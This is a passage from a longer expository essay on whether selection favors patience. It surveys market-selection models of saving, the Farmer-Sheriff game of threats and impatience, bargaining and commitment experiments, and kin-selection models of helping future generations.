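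Selection can favor patience when populations are separate, because some can survive while others die out. Suppose there are 1,000 valleys, half settled only by patient families and half only by impatient ones. Each year, a patient valley has a one-in-2,000 chance of a fire that kills everyone in it, and an impatient valley has a one-in-1,000 chance. After 1,000 years, about 303 patient valleys and 184 impatient ones are left. If the survivors then resettle the empty valleys in proportion to their numbers, the patient families' share rises from 50% to 62%.

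This requires the valleys to burn independently. *Courting disaster* notes that fitness varies most between generations when a single disaster affects the entire population, and a fire that reached all 1,000 valleys would leave no survivors to resettle them. Okabe and colleagues find that a population is much more likely to survive if its members live in different places with different histories. If a settlement has a 10% chance of dying out in a century, the chance that ten independent settlements all die out in the same century is one in ten billion. A type that sends some of its offspring elsewhere can therefore outlast one that stays at home, even if neither does anything to prevent fires.

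Migration between valleys can remove the patient type's advantage. Suppose clearing dry brush lowers patient families' yearly growth rate by 0.1 percentage points. Impatient families who move into a patient valley get the same protection without clearing brush, so their numbers rise by 0.1% a year relative to those of the patient families. The lower risk of fire raises the ratio of patient valleys to impatient ones by only 0.05% a year. Patience can spread in this example only if such moves are rare, or if so few families usually settle each new valley that many valleys start with only one type.

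## Models of saving: patient and impatient investors in one market

Even in a valley without fires, patient families can increase their share of the wealth because they save more than impatient ones. If the two types trade with each other, the impatient can also borrow from the patient, and their repayments then transfer wealth to the patient. Economists use the term "market selection" for this shift of wealth toward certain kinds of investor.

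### Ramsey's two classes

Ramsey ended his 1928 paper on saving by considering a society of families that last forever. Each family discounts future utility at its own constant rate, and all face the same interest rate. A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate keeps saving, and its consumption rises until the family reaches Bliss, the upper limit of utility. A family whose discount rate is above the interest rate spends its capital and borrows until it can barely stay alive. Ramsey concluded that society would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level."

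A family that doesn't discount the future ends up in the thrifty class, but so do many families that discount it. If the interest rate settles at 2%, a family that discounts at 1.9% also reaches Bliss. Ramsey assumed that Bliss requires only a finite income, so both families stop accumulating at the same point, and the non-discounting family has no advantage.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of the conjecture for households that cannot borrow. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital, and the interest rate equals its discount rate. If that rate is 1% and everyone else discounts at 4%, the others don't save, because a 1% return is too low for them. They would like to borrow at 1% but can't, so they live on their wages and own no capital.

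The ban on borrowing protects these households. If they could borrow against their future wages, they would consume more now, and repayments would later take a growing share of their wages until they had almost nothing left to consume.

Ramsey's last page had little influence for decades. Attanasio notes in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving* that Per Krusell and Anthony Smith returned to the idea 70 years later, when they tried to match US wealth inequality using a model with three levels of patience.

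### The survival index

A fortune's growth depends on judgment as well as patience, since a patient investor with bad judgment may lose their savings. Blume and Easley (2006) combined the two influences in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, as the case of logarithmic utility shows.

Suppose that savings grow by a factor R each year, and that an investor with discount factor δ gets utility ln c from consuming c. Consuming one more unit now adds 1/c to its utility. If it saves the unit instead, it has R more units next year, each worth δ/c′ today, where c′ is next year's consumption. Under the best plan the two uses are equally good, so c′ = δRc. An investor who consumes a share 1 − δ of its wealth every year meets this condition whatever R is, because its wealth, and so its consumption, grows by a factor δR each year.

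An investor with a discount factor of 0.99 therefore consumes 1% of its wealth a year, and one with a factor of 0.96 consumes 4%. If they earn the same return, the ratio of the patient investor's wealth to the impatient investor's grows by a factor of 0.99/0.96, or about 1.031, every year. If the patient investor starts with 1% of their combined wealth, it has half after about 150 years and 99% after about 300.

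Now suppose returns depend on a yearly coin toss. Investors can buy one security that pays out on heads and another that pays out on tails. With logarithmic utility, an investor who thinks heads has probability q puts a share q of its savings into the first and 1 − q into the second. If the heads security costs P per unit of payout, heads multiplies the investor's wealth by δq/P. Everyone pays the same P, so it cancels when we compare two investors, and heads multiplies the ratio of their wealth by δ₁q₁/(δ₂q₂). For tails, 1 − q replaces q.

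If the true probability of heads is p, the logarithm of this ratio changes on average by the difference between the two investors' values of

ln δ + p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Subtracting p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is the same for both, gives the survival index:

s = ln δ − [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The part in brackets is the relative entropy, which measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The investor with the highest index ends up with all the wealth. For a fair coin, the indices of three investors are:

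| Investor | ln δ | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 0.99, correct beliefs | −0.010 | 0 | −0.010 |
| Factor 0.99, thinks heads has a 60% chance | −0.010 | 0.020 | −0.030 |
| Factor 0.96, correct beliefs | −0.041 | 0 | −0.041 |

The patient investor with the wrong belief loses money on its bets, but it saves enough to outlast the impatient investor who bets correctly. If its belief were slightly more wrong, putting the chance of heads above about 62%, the impatient investor would win. Luck also matters for a long time. The chance that the patient investor has gained on the impatient one is about 69% after 100 years and 95% after 1,000.

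### Other utility functions

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, explain why the same index determines which investors survive under many other utility functions. They assume that markets are complete, meaning investors can trade claims on every possible event at every date, and that the economy's total income stays within fixed limits.

In equilibrium, everyone adjusts their consumption until an extra unit at any date is worth its price to them. For two investors with correct beliefs and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.96, the value of an extra unit to the impatient investor, divided by its value to the patient one, must therefore grow by a factor of 1.031 a year. After 300 years the ratio is 10,000 times as large. The patient investor can never consume more than the economy's total income, so extra consumption never becomes worthless to it. The ratio can therefore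 keep growing only if extra consumption becomes ever more valuable to the impatient investor, which happens only if its consumption falls toward zero. Attitudes to risk can change how fast this happens but not which investor survives.

Discounting can ruin an owner even without competition from more patient rivals. Blume and Easley report a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms with uncertain earnings. A firm that maximizes its expected discounted dividends is almost certain to fail eventually, because it pays out money it would need in a long series of bad years. Firms that follow some other rules have a chance of lasting forever.

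### Patience is relative

Under complete markets and bounded income, an investor wins by having a higher discount factor than its rivals, whatever the exact value. An investor with a factor of 0.99 drives out one with 0.96, but then loses to a newcomer with 0.999, so any positive discount rate can lose to a lower one. In the models of reproduction, by contrast, selection favored one rate, set by growth and mortality, and a type could lose by being too patient.

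Patient investors displace impatient ones more slowly when discount rates are lower. If both investors have the same beliefs, one with a discount factor of 0.999 takes about 1,000 years to go from 1% to 99% of the wealth against a rival with 0.99. An investor with 0.9999 takes about 10,000 years to do the same against a rival with 0.999.

Small errors of judgment also become more important. If a fair coin decides returns, an investor with a discount factor of almost 1 who thinks heads has a 52.2% chance loses all advantage over a rival with a factor of 0.999 who knows the true odds. A market could therefore move quickly from rates of 4% to rates of 1%, after which accurate beliefs would help investors more than further patience.

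*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two kinds of investors who learn. Bayesian investors update the probabilities they assign to a set of possible models, while "no-regret" learners adjust their bets according to past results. An investor's regret is the logarithm of the wealth it would have had under the best fixed division of its money, chosen in hindsight, minus the logarithm of its actual wealth. A no-regret learner's average regret per period falls toward zero.

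Easley and colleagues prove that an investor survives only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some fixed amount. If a Bayesian starts with a finite list of models that includes the true one, its regret stays bounded on average, so it beats a no-regret learner whose regret grows even as slowly as the logarithm of time. But if the true model isn't on the list, or if the Bayesian makes tiny random errors in its updates, the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to time and the no-regret learner wins.

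These investors differ only in how they learn, because the model leaves out consumption and therefore patience. But the effects of learning and patience are easy to compare. In Blume and Easley's formula, an investor who must estimate one unknown probability falls behind by roughly half the logarithm of the number of periods. After 300 years this is less than 3 on the logarithmic scale, while a discount factor of 0.99 rather than 0.96 has added 9.2. A patient investor who learns slowly therefore beats an impatient one who knew the odds from the start. A Bayesian with the wrong list of models does not have this advantage, because its losses grow as fast as its gains from saving.

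### A discount rate of exactly zero

Blume and Easley assume discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, and their results do not extend in any simple way to a factor of 1, which means a discount rate of zero. The advantage of lower rates therefore does not by itself show that a rate of zero would beat every positive rate. By the rule for logarithmic utility, an investor with a factor of 1 would consume a share 1 − 1 = 0 of its wealth, so it would save everything and never consume.

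As patient investors come to own more of the wealth in an economy with constant income, the interest rate falls toward their discount rate. At an interest rate of zero, the right to receive one unit a year forever has an infinite price. Anyone with a permanent income could then afford anything, so supply could not meet demand.

An investor could still simply follow a rule of saving everything. Blume and Easley studied such rules in 1992, without asking whether they maximize anything, and found that an investor comes to own nearly all the wealth if it saves at the highest rate and divides its savings among securities according to the true probabilities. An investor that consumes nothing would therefore gain about 1% a year on a rival with a factor of 0.99, and would go from 1% to 99% of the wealth in about 900 years. Yet their later work counts an investor as having vanished if its consumption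 tends to zero, so this investor would vanish by that definition even while its share of the wealth grew.

### Growing economies and habits

In the earlier example of an economy where capital earns 5% a year, a non-discounting family's consumption grew by 2.5% a year because its σ, the measure of how fast extra consumption loses value, was 2. Suppose this family has neighbors who discount at 1% a year but have σ = 1. By the same formula, their consumption grows at (5% − 1%)/1, or 4% a year, so the ratio of their consumption to the non-discounting family's doubles about every 46 years. The non-discounting family cares about its descendants as much as about itself, but it falls behind neighbors who have a pure time preference because it expects its descendants to be rich and sees less value than they do in giving to the rich.

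This is possible because income in this economy has no upper limit. Blume and Easley show that if total income grows at a steady rate g, survival also depends on the curvature of utility, σ. Among investors with correct beliefs, the one with the lowest value of roughly ρ + σg survives, where ρ is the discount rate. In a shrinking economy, a high σ becomes an advantage. If income is constant, σg is zero and only the discount rate matters. An investor who doesn't discount could therefore lose share of wealth through centuries of growth, but would start to gain it back once growth stopped, provided they still had some wealth left.

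Habits can also change the result. In *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012), investors compare their consumption with a standard of living that follows the economy's past income. When that standard rises, an investor with a strong habit needs to consume more to feel equally well off, and so has a reason to save. Muraviev finds that in a growing economy, other things being equal, the investor with the strongest habit survives if σ is above 1, and the one with the weakest habit survives if σ is below 1.

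For example, suppose that the economy grows by 2% a year and two investors both have σ = 2. The first doesn't discount and has no habit, so its total is 0 + 2 × 2%, or 4%. The second discounts at 1% but cares only about its consumption relative to the standard, which in Muraviev's model lowers its effective σ to 1. This lowers its total by 2 percentage points, more than the 1 point that discounting adds. Its total is therefore 1% + 1 × 2%, or 3%, and it drives out the first.

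All of these investors add up expected utility over time. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains Jaroslav Borovička's 2020 result that investors with wrong beliefs can survive and even dominate when preferences separate dislike of risk from willingness to move consumption between dates. Optimists hold more of the risky asset and earn its extra return for bearing risk, although the larger swings in their wealth slow its long-run growth.

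### Missing markets

Real investors can't trade claims on every event. Blume and Easley give an example in which two investors have the same discount factor and buy the same asset, which doubles their money every period. One knows this, while the other always expects its money to triple. Their shared utility function makes them save more when they expect a higher return, so the first saves a quarter of its wealth each period and the second saves three eighths.

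Both then earn the same actual return, and the optimist's wealth relative to the other's grows by half every period. If they start out equal, the investor who was right has less than 3% of their combined wealth after nine periods. That investor would like to bet against the optimist, but no available security allows it. Blume and Easley note that the result in an example of this kind would reverse with a full set of securities.

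The optimist wins here by saving more, as a more patient investor would. If a market rewards high saving, it does so whether the saving comes from patience or from false hopes. Blume and Easley also describe an example by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay in which the market contains only money and one risky asset, and an investor with correct beliefs and little impatience still loses everything. Tarek Coury and Emanuela Sciubba show that in incomplete markets some false beliefs survive whatever the investors' discount factors.

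### Death, heirs and newcomers

The investors in most of these models live forever. Ramsey also considered people who die and take no interest in their heirs. In that case, a patient person builds up capital when young and spends it before dying, and another person of the same kind starts from nothing. The patient and the impatient each own a constant amount of capital as a group, so the patient never come to own all the capital.

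If people leave their wealth to heirs, the outcome depends on how patient the heirs are. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998) study a model in which some people die each period and leave everything to descendants with randomly drawn discount factors. More patient people are richer on average, but they don't end up with all the wealth.

Suppose the factors are 0.99 and 0.96, one owner in 30 dies each year, and half of all heirs are patient, whether or not their parents were. The patient half of the population then ends up with about 70% of the wealth. If instead nine heirs in ten are like their parents, the patient half ends up with about 90%.

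A patient ancestor may be able to bind an impatient heir by contract. *Childless Aristocrats* (Gobbi and Goñi, 2019) studies settlements, contracts that limited what British aristocratic heirs could do with an estate and reserved part of it for unborn generations. Heirs usually signed them at their weddings if the head of the family was still alive. Gobbi and Goñi find that settlements lowered childlessness to the natural rate of about 2.4%, which helped the dynasties survive.

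New people can also enter the market without inheriting anything. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, find two possible outcomes in a growing population. Either the most patient people own all the capital, as in Ramsey's conjecture, or some less patient people own part of it. The interest rate may have to stay above the lowest discount rate to make newcomers save. Less patient people whose discount rates are still below the interest rate then also have a reason to save. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

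Newcomers can weaken selection for good judgment too. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020), newcomers with random beliefs replace people who die, and everyone bets on a signal whose true probability is the average of people's beliefs. That probability keeps changing, and nobody lives long enough to learn it precisely. People who make bold bets and happen to be right become very rich, and the market doesn't favor accurate beliefs.

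Still, richer people tend to be more patient. Kreiner, Lassen and colleagues (2019) measured the patience of middle-aged Danes in experiments with real money and compared it with official records of their wealth. More patient people ranked higher in wealth, even after allowing for education, income and their parents' wealth. This fits a market that rewards patience within a lifetime, but we can't tell from one generation whether patient people would eventually own everything.

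Savers must also be able to keep what they save. A tax that takes the same share of everyone's wealth doesn't change the ratio between two fortunes. But a ruler or a mob might take half of the patient investors' wealth and nothing from anyone else. If this happens more than once every 23 years on average, an investor with a discount factor of 0.99 will tend to become poorer relative to one with 0.96. A growing fortune may itself attract such seizures.

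### From wealth to copies

Even if patient investors keep their wealth, their preferences don't necessarily spread. Blume and Easley call their models "distinctly not biological" because nothing in them corresponds to genes or genetic inheritance. If 1% of people are patient and every couple raises two children, patient people may come to own 99% of the wealth and still be 1% of the population.

Patience spreads among people only if owners use their wealth to raise children who share their preferences. Stefanski and Trew (2023), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, list three conditions for this: people differ in patience, children resemble their parents in it, and patient people have more children. In their model, parents care about family size and the welfare of future generations, and they can spend money on consumption, children or land. Patient parents spend more on both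 children and land, and the children inherit their parents' discount factor. In the long run, the most patient dynasty dominates in both numbers and wealth.

Dividing an estate among more children leaves each with less, but a patient family's wealth may grow fast enough to make up for this. With annual discount factors of 0.99 and 0.96, a patient family's wealth relative to an impatient family's grows by a factor of 2.5 over 30 years. If children cost nothing to raise, a patient couple could have five children to an impatient couple's two, and the ratio of wealth between the two families' children would be the same as it was between their parents.

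Stefanski and Trew use their model to explain why global real interest rates fell from 11–12% in the 14th century to 2–3% today. They find that selection for patience can account for most of the decline. Rates fell for hundreds of years before the 19th century while life expectancy barely rose, so longer lives, which might also have made people more patient, seem unlikely to explain that early decline. The evidence for selection is indirect, because they infer the spread of patience from interest rates and a model, and they found few studies of whether patient people have more children.

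If rich people have fewer children than poor people, market selection favors patient investors while natural selection works against them. They own more and more, but their share of the population shrinks.

Preferences can also spread by teaching. In *The impact of growth on the transmission of patience* (Grazzini 2026), parents try to make their children patient, and economic growth affects how hard they try. People may also imitate rich neighbors. Blume and Easley leave imitation out of their models, but they suggest that in a slow market, such as housing in Ithaca, New York, people may learn from one another faster than they trade. However, someone who copies a neighbor's saving may not acquire the neighbor's concern for the future, and may stop saving when it is no longer profitable.

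## Models of conflict: when patience can be exploited

A raider can threaten a patient family with losses that an impatient family would ignore. Suppose he demands grain in return for sparing a family's saplings, which will be worth 145 sacks when they mature in 500 years. A patient family would give up to 145 sacks, but a family that discounts at 1% a year would give only one. If the raider has to use two sacks of grain to make the threat, he will leave the impatient family alone.

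Impatience protects the second family much as a public vow never to pay would. In the models of saving, nobody could threaten anybody, and patience was usually an advantage. Levine, Modica and colleagues ask in *Evolution of Impatience* (2015) whether selection could favor impatience when threats are possible.

### The Farmer-Sheriff game

The model has a large population of Farmers and Sheriffs who meet at random, and everyone starts each round with one bushel of wheat. A Farmer who doesn't meet a Sheriff invests k bushels in the first period, eats the rest, and harvests Ak^α bushels in the second. If A is 1 and α is 0.5, the harvest is √k. A patient Farmer, with a discount factor of 1, then invests 0.25 bushels and harvests 0.5, for a total of 1.25. A Farmer with a discount factor of 0.5 invests only 0.0625 and ends up with 1.1875.

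When a Farmer meets a Sheriff, the Sheriff first observes the Farmer's discount factor, invests some wheat in the means of punishment, and makes a demand. The Farmer then invests as before and decides whether to pay. In the second period the Farmer harvests, receives an extra gain g from the encounter (such as protection from a landlord), and hands over any payment. If the Farmer hasn't paid in full, the Sheriff punishes it in the third period. An investment of k bushels in punishment destroys ABk^α bushels, where B is greater than 1 because destroying wheat is easier than growing it.

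Punishment comes one period after payment, so a Farmer with discount factor δ will pay at most δ times what the punishment would destroy. The Sheriff demands exactly that much, and the Farmer pays. Impatience lowers the demand because the Farmer will pay less to avoid any given punishment, and because the Sheriff, expecting less, invests less in the threat. The table gives the results in bushels for a patient Sheriff when B is 1.2 and g is 0.5.

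| | Farmer with discount factor 1 | Farmer with discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer's total without a Sheriff | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Sheriff's investment in punishment | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Loss if the Farmer refuses | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Sheriff's demand | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Farmer's total with a Sheriff | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| Sheriff's total | 1.36 | 1.09 |

Fitness in this model is total wheat, counted equally in every period. The patient Farmer therefore wants exactly what selection favors, but still does worse than the impatient one whenever a Sheriff appears.

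### A mixture of patient and impatient Farmers

An impatient Farmer loses 0.0625 bushels in every round but saves 0.54 bushels in each encounter with a Sheriff. A Farmer therefore does better by being impatient once more than about 12% of its encounters are with Sheriffs.

Neither patient nor impatient Farmers are evolutionarily stable on their own. If all Farmers are patient, Sheriffs multiply until they make up about 79% of the population, and everyone's fitness falls to 1.08. A rare impatient Farmer would then have a fitness of 1.44, so impatient Farmers spread. If all Farmers are impatient, Sheriffs always do worse than Farmers and die out, after which patient Farmers can invade.

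Levine and colleagues prove that for any impatient discount factor between 0 and 1, some values of g lead to a stable mixture of Sheriffs and both types of Farmer. Their theorem assumes that punishment is effective enough relative to α. This example doesn't meet that condition, but the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and their equations still give a stable mixture of 12% Sheriffs and 88% Farmers, with 39% of the Farmers impatient. If Sheriffs become more common than this, the share of Farmers who are impatient rises, and Sheriffs find fewer Farmers worth threatening.

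In another version of the model, Farmers can have any discount factor from 0 to 1. This version uses an approximation that assumes their factors stay close to the average. In the example, the average settles at about 0.85 and Sheriffs make up 6% of the population. More destructive punishment lowers the Farmers' discount factor, while larger gains from encounters raise it.

Sheriffs, on the other hand, always evolve toward a discount factor of 1, because building up the means to threaten others is an investment like any other, and patience helps with it. Against a patient Farmer, a Sheriff with a factor of 0.5 invests 0.09 bushels and collects 0.36, for a profit of 0.27, while a patient Sheriff invests 0.36 and collects 0.72, for a profit of 0.36.

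Average fitness in the stable mixture, where Sheriffs are patient and Farmers are impatient, is lower than it would be if the roles were reversed. Wheat that Sheriffs invest in punishment is wasted, so average fitness would be highest if Sheriffs had a discount factor of 0 and never made threats, while Farmers had a factor of 1 and invested fully. With 75% Farmers, the average would then be 1.28, compared with 1.22 in the stable mixture. But if Sheriffs are patient, the Farmers' impatience raises average fitness, which would be only 1.08 if Farmers were patient too.

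Levine and colleagues suggest that different social roles may therefore lead to different degrees of patience, and they cite evidence linking impatience to economically unsuccessful families. The waiting costs described earlier would produce the same pattern without any threats, because they fall most heavily on people with little capital.

### Games that reward patience

In bargaining, the patient side usually has the advantage, because delay postpones a reward instead of a punishment. In the model of Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and each rejection delays the next offer by one period. Let x be the first player's share when it proposes and y the second player's share when it proposes. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other indifferent between accepting and waiting to propose, so

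1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x,

which gives x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If the player who proposes first has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other player has one of 0.96, the first gets 81% of the pie. If the less patient player proposes first, the more patient one still gets 80%. A player with a discount factor of exactly 1 gets the whole pie against any opponent who discounts.

The formula gives 0/0 when neither player discounts. Neither loses anything by waiting, so neither has a reason to give way. A small risk of losing the pie is enough to give the formula a definite answer. If each rejection carries a 1% chance that the pie disappears, both players act as if their discount factors were 0.99, and whoever proposes first gets 50.3%.

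*Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024) tested the advantage of patience in bargaining by randomly assigning people different delays. Each rejected offer postponed one bargainer's payment by a week and the other's by a month. The bargainers with the shorter delay did better, as the theory predicts, but the average effects were less than 3.5% of the amount being divided, and about half of all opening offers were equal splits. When everyone had to wait an extra week even after an immediate agreement, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

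Patience also helps people cooperate when they meet repeatedly. Suppose two neighbors share an irrigation ditch, and each gets 3 units a year if both maintain it and 1 if neither does. A neighbor who shirks while the other works gets 5 that year, but only 1 a year afterward, because the other never works again. With a discount factor of δ, working is worth 3/(1 − δ) and shirking is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so a neighbor keeps working if δ is at least 0.5. A neighbor who doesn't discount the future easily meets this condition, even if the arrangement has a 1% chance each year of ending for other reasons.

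Even here, the impatient neighbor may get the better deal. A neighbor with a discount factor of 0.4 would shirk if working earned it 3 units a year, but would work for 3.4. A patient partner can pay it the extra 0.4 at the end of each year in which it works, and keep 2.6. Levine and colleagues describe a similar result in a model of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, where less patient members need a larger payment to stick to the agreement.

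Patience makes more agreements enforceable, including bad ones. A player that cares about next year will work to keep a partner's cooperation, but it will also pay tribute to avoid punishment. Levine and colleagues note that some repeated games therefore have equilibria that are worse for the players than the single-round equilibrium.

### Whether others can see patience

Impatience protects a Farmer only if Sheriffs know about it. Sheriffs who can't tell patient Farmers from impatient ones must make the same demand of everyone. When both types comply, they lose the same amount. When the demand is too high for impatient Farmers, they refuse, and the punishment takes at least as much from them as complying takes from patient Farmers. The patient Farmer is therefore always ahead by at least the 0.0625 bushels it gains from investing more, and impatient Farmers die out.

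Levine and colleagues generalize this argument. A patient player in their model chooses whatever gives the highest fitness against its opponent's behavior, so an impatient player can do better only if opponents treat it differently. When preferences are hidden, selection therefore favors patient Farmers, but this doesn't make Farmers better off. Once only patient Farmers are left, Sheriffs increase to 79% of the population and fitness falls to 1.08, as before.

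If Sheriffs recognize a Farmer's type in half of their encounters, impatience is advantageous only when at least 23% of encounters are with Sheriffs, instead of 12%. Levine and colleagues suggest that Sheriffs could infer a Farmer's patience from its parents' behavior, since patience is inherited. A patient Farmer might then try to look impatient. But if Sheriffs judge by investment, it would have to invest as little as an impatient Farmer, and would lose the same 0.0625 bushels.

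The Farmer-Sheriff game is an instance of a much more general result. In *What to Maximize if You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2003) consider games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions and can see one another's preferences. They prove that in almost every such game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences away from fitness, some amount of distortion raises the player's fitness. A slight distortion barely lowers the player's fitness directly, because small departures from a maximum make little difference. The distortion also changes how opponents respond, which usually has a much larger effect on the player's fitness.

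The same comparison applies to a Farmer whose discount factor falls from 1 to 0.99. Its total without a Sheriff falls by 0.000025 bushels, while a patient Sheriff's demand falls by 0.014. This slight impatience leaves the Farmer better off if more than about 0.2% of its encounters are with Sheriffs. As long as some Sheriffs remain and can see discount factors, a factor of exactly 1 is never best for a Farmer who gives in to threats.

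The general theorem doesn't determine which direction of distortion is useful, so it isn't a general argument for impatience. In one example, Heifetz and colleagues find that selection favors overconfidence. Two players choose how much effort to make, and each player's effort lowers the return on the other's. With one set of parameter values, players come to overestimate the basic return on their own effort by 5.3% if they can always see each other's preferences, by 2.6% if they can see them half the time, and not at all if they never can.

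How much information is enough also depends on its quality. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in 2007 that even a rare chance to see an opponent's preferences clearly can make some otherwise stable outcomes unstable. *A note on evolution of preferences* adds that if signals about an opponent's preferences are almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium (an outcome in which any player who changed its action alone would do worse) is evolutionarily stable, however often the signals come. A Sheriff who occasionally learns exactly how patient a Farmer is may therefore matter more than many Sheriffs who have only a vague impression.

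In bargaining, by contrast, a player gains by seeming patient. Kim and colleagues controlled what each side believed about the other by telling both about the payment delays. They also measured some participants' actual time preferences after the bargaining, and found almost no statistically significant relationship between those preferences and how the participants had bargained.

### Committing not to yield

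A non-discounting Farmer might stay patient and still avoid exploitation by refusing to pay. If Sheriffs know that this Farmer never pays, they have no reason to invest in punishing it. It then gets the full harvest and the whole gain from the encounter, a total of 1.75 bushels, while an impatient Farmer gets 1.51 and a patient one that pays gets 1.03. In the stable mixture, a Farmer that refuses to pay would have a fitness of 1.31, compared with 1.22 for everyone else, so its type would spread.

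Levine and colleagues leave out a Farmer that always prefers to refuse, because the Farmers in their model differ only in their discount factors. The Farmer-Sheriff result seems to contradict a proof by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya that a stable outcome must be efficient when players can see one another's preferences. Levine and colleagues point out that the proof assumes every possible preference is present in the population, including a preference for each action whatever the opponent does. The Farmer that always prefers to refuse has one of these preferences, and impatience survives in the Farmer-Sheriff game partly because this better defense isn't available.

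A refuser could hate giving in, or it could want only wheat and follow a rule against paying. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* considers agents that can follow strategies other than maximizing their own utility function. Allowing such strategies undermines earlier conclusions that selection can favor preferences that differ from fitness, but the strategies may take more resources to learn and carry out. In the stable mixture, the rule against paying leaves the Farmer better off if it uses up less than about 0.08 bushels a round.

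The rule is easy to keep against the Sheriffs in this model. They demand as much from a patient Farmer as they can destroy, so the Farmer ends up with 1.03 bushels whether it pays or takes the punishment. Sheriffs that made the same threat but demanded only 0.36 bushels would be harder to resist. A Farmer that paid them would have 1.39 bushels, while one that refused would have 1.75 if the Sheriff knew in advance that it would refuse and 1.03 if not. Refusing would therefore leave the Farmer better off on average only if more than half of the Sheriffs knew in advance.

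Patience may help a Farmer become known for refusing to pay. With these smaller demands, each punishment leaves the Farmer 0.36 bushels worse off than paying would, and each later encounter with a Sheriff who knows its reputation leaves it 0.36 bushels better off. A Farmer that does not discount the future would accept ten punishments to gain eleven such encounters. A Farmer that gives each encounter half the weight of the one before would not accept two punishments, no matter how many such encounters followed.

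Sheriffs can make commitments too. If a Sheriff always invests 0.36 bushels and punishes anyone who refuses, it ends up with 0.64 when it meets a refuser, and the refuser ends up with 1.03. Both would have done better if the Sheriff had never made the threat. Thomas Schelling, the economist who first explained how limiting one's own choices can strengthen a bargaining position, warned that this kind of deadlock can happen when both sides commit at once.

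Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested his ideas by having pairs of people divide 12 euros. One person proposed a division and the other could accept or reject it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, responders could first commit to reject anything below a chosen amount. In theory they should have demanded 10 euros, but they typically demanded about half of the money. When both sides could commit, both tended to choose an equal split, and in later rounds they almost always agreed. Perhaps people demanded less than the theory predicts because they cared about fairness, so the experiment may be a poor guide to raiders and Sheriffs.

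A population of refusers is also hard to maintain. Sheriffs gain nothing from refusers and die out. Without Sheriffs, nothing tests whether a Farmer would pay, so patient Farmers that would pay do as well as refusers, or slightly better if the rule against paying reduces fitness. Once these patient Farmers make up more than about 69% of all Farmers, a few Sheriffs can invade again.

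## Models of shared benefits: when rivals gain from an agent's foresight

A patient family can also become a smaller share of the population even when nobody threatens it. The trees it plants to prevent a landslide in 500 years may also protect newcomers and the descendants of neighbors who planted nothing and used that effort to raise more children.

Under William Hamilton's rule, a gene that lowers its carrier's reproductive success by c and raises another individual's by b spreads if b times the relatedness between the two is greater than c. The rule has no term for delay. Time matters only because the carrier's relatedness to the people at a given place tends to fall as people move in and out.

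Suppose relatedness starts at 1 and falls by 10% a generation. After 20 generations it is about 0.12, so the benefit of the trees must be more than eight times the sacrifice made to plant them. With generations of 25 years, this is a discount rate of about 0.4% a year. If relatedness never fell, selection would give the future benefit the same weight as an immediate one.

### Helping whoever lives there next

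Lehmann (2007), in *The evolution of trans-generational altruism*, worked out this decay for a population divided into a very large number of groups. Each group has N adults, who produce many young and then die. Each of the young moves to another group with probability m, and N of the young in each group survive to become its next adults. An individual can lower its own output of young by C, and in return its group's total output rises by Bₜ after t generations. Helping spreads if

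B₀/N + B₁(1 − m)/N + B₂(1 − m)²/N + … > C.

The weight (1 − m)ᵗ/N is the chance that a member of the group t generations later descends from the helper. Its ancestors must have stayed in the group for all t generations, which has probability (1 − m)ᵗ, and its ancestor among the original N adults must have been the helper, which has probability 1/N.

In groups of ten with 10% dispersal, a single benefit 20 generations away must total 82 times the cost for selection to favor it, or about eight times the cost for each member. A permanent improvement that starts in the next generation needs to give each member only 1/9 of the cost in every generation, because the weights 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on add up to 9. With 1% dispersal, the weights add up to 99, so 1/99 of the cost is enough. An agent that valued all future members of its group equally would accept the cost of any permanent improvement,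 however small, so selection would still work against some of its choices.

The helper's own descendants are the only relatives who count in this formula. Neighbors may also carry the gene for helping, but helping them today increases the competition the helper's young face for the group's N places. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* explains that in the simplest model of this kind, the gain from living among relatives and the loss from competing with them cancel exactly. Delayed help can still spread even when it harms the helper, because it goes to descendants who don't compete with the helper's own young.

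Lower dispersal makes the weights more equal but also weakens selection. In Lehmann's equations, the strength of selection is proportional to one minus the relatedness between neighbors. In groups of ten, this factor is 0.70 when 10% of the young disperse and 0.02 when 0.1% do. If nobody disperses, delayed benefits have no effect, because the recipients compete only with one another for a fixed number of places.

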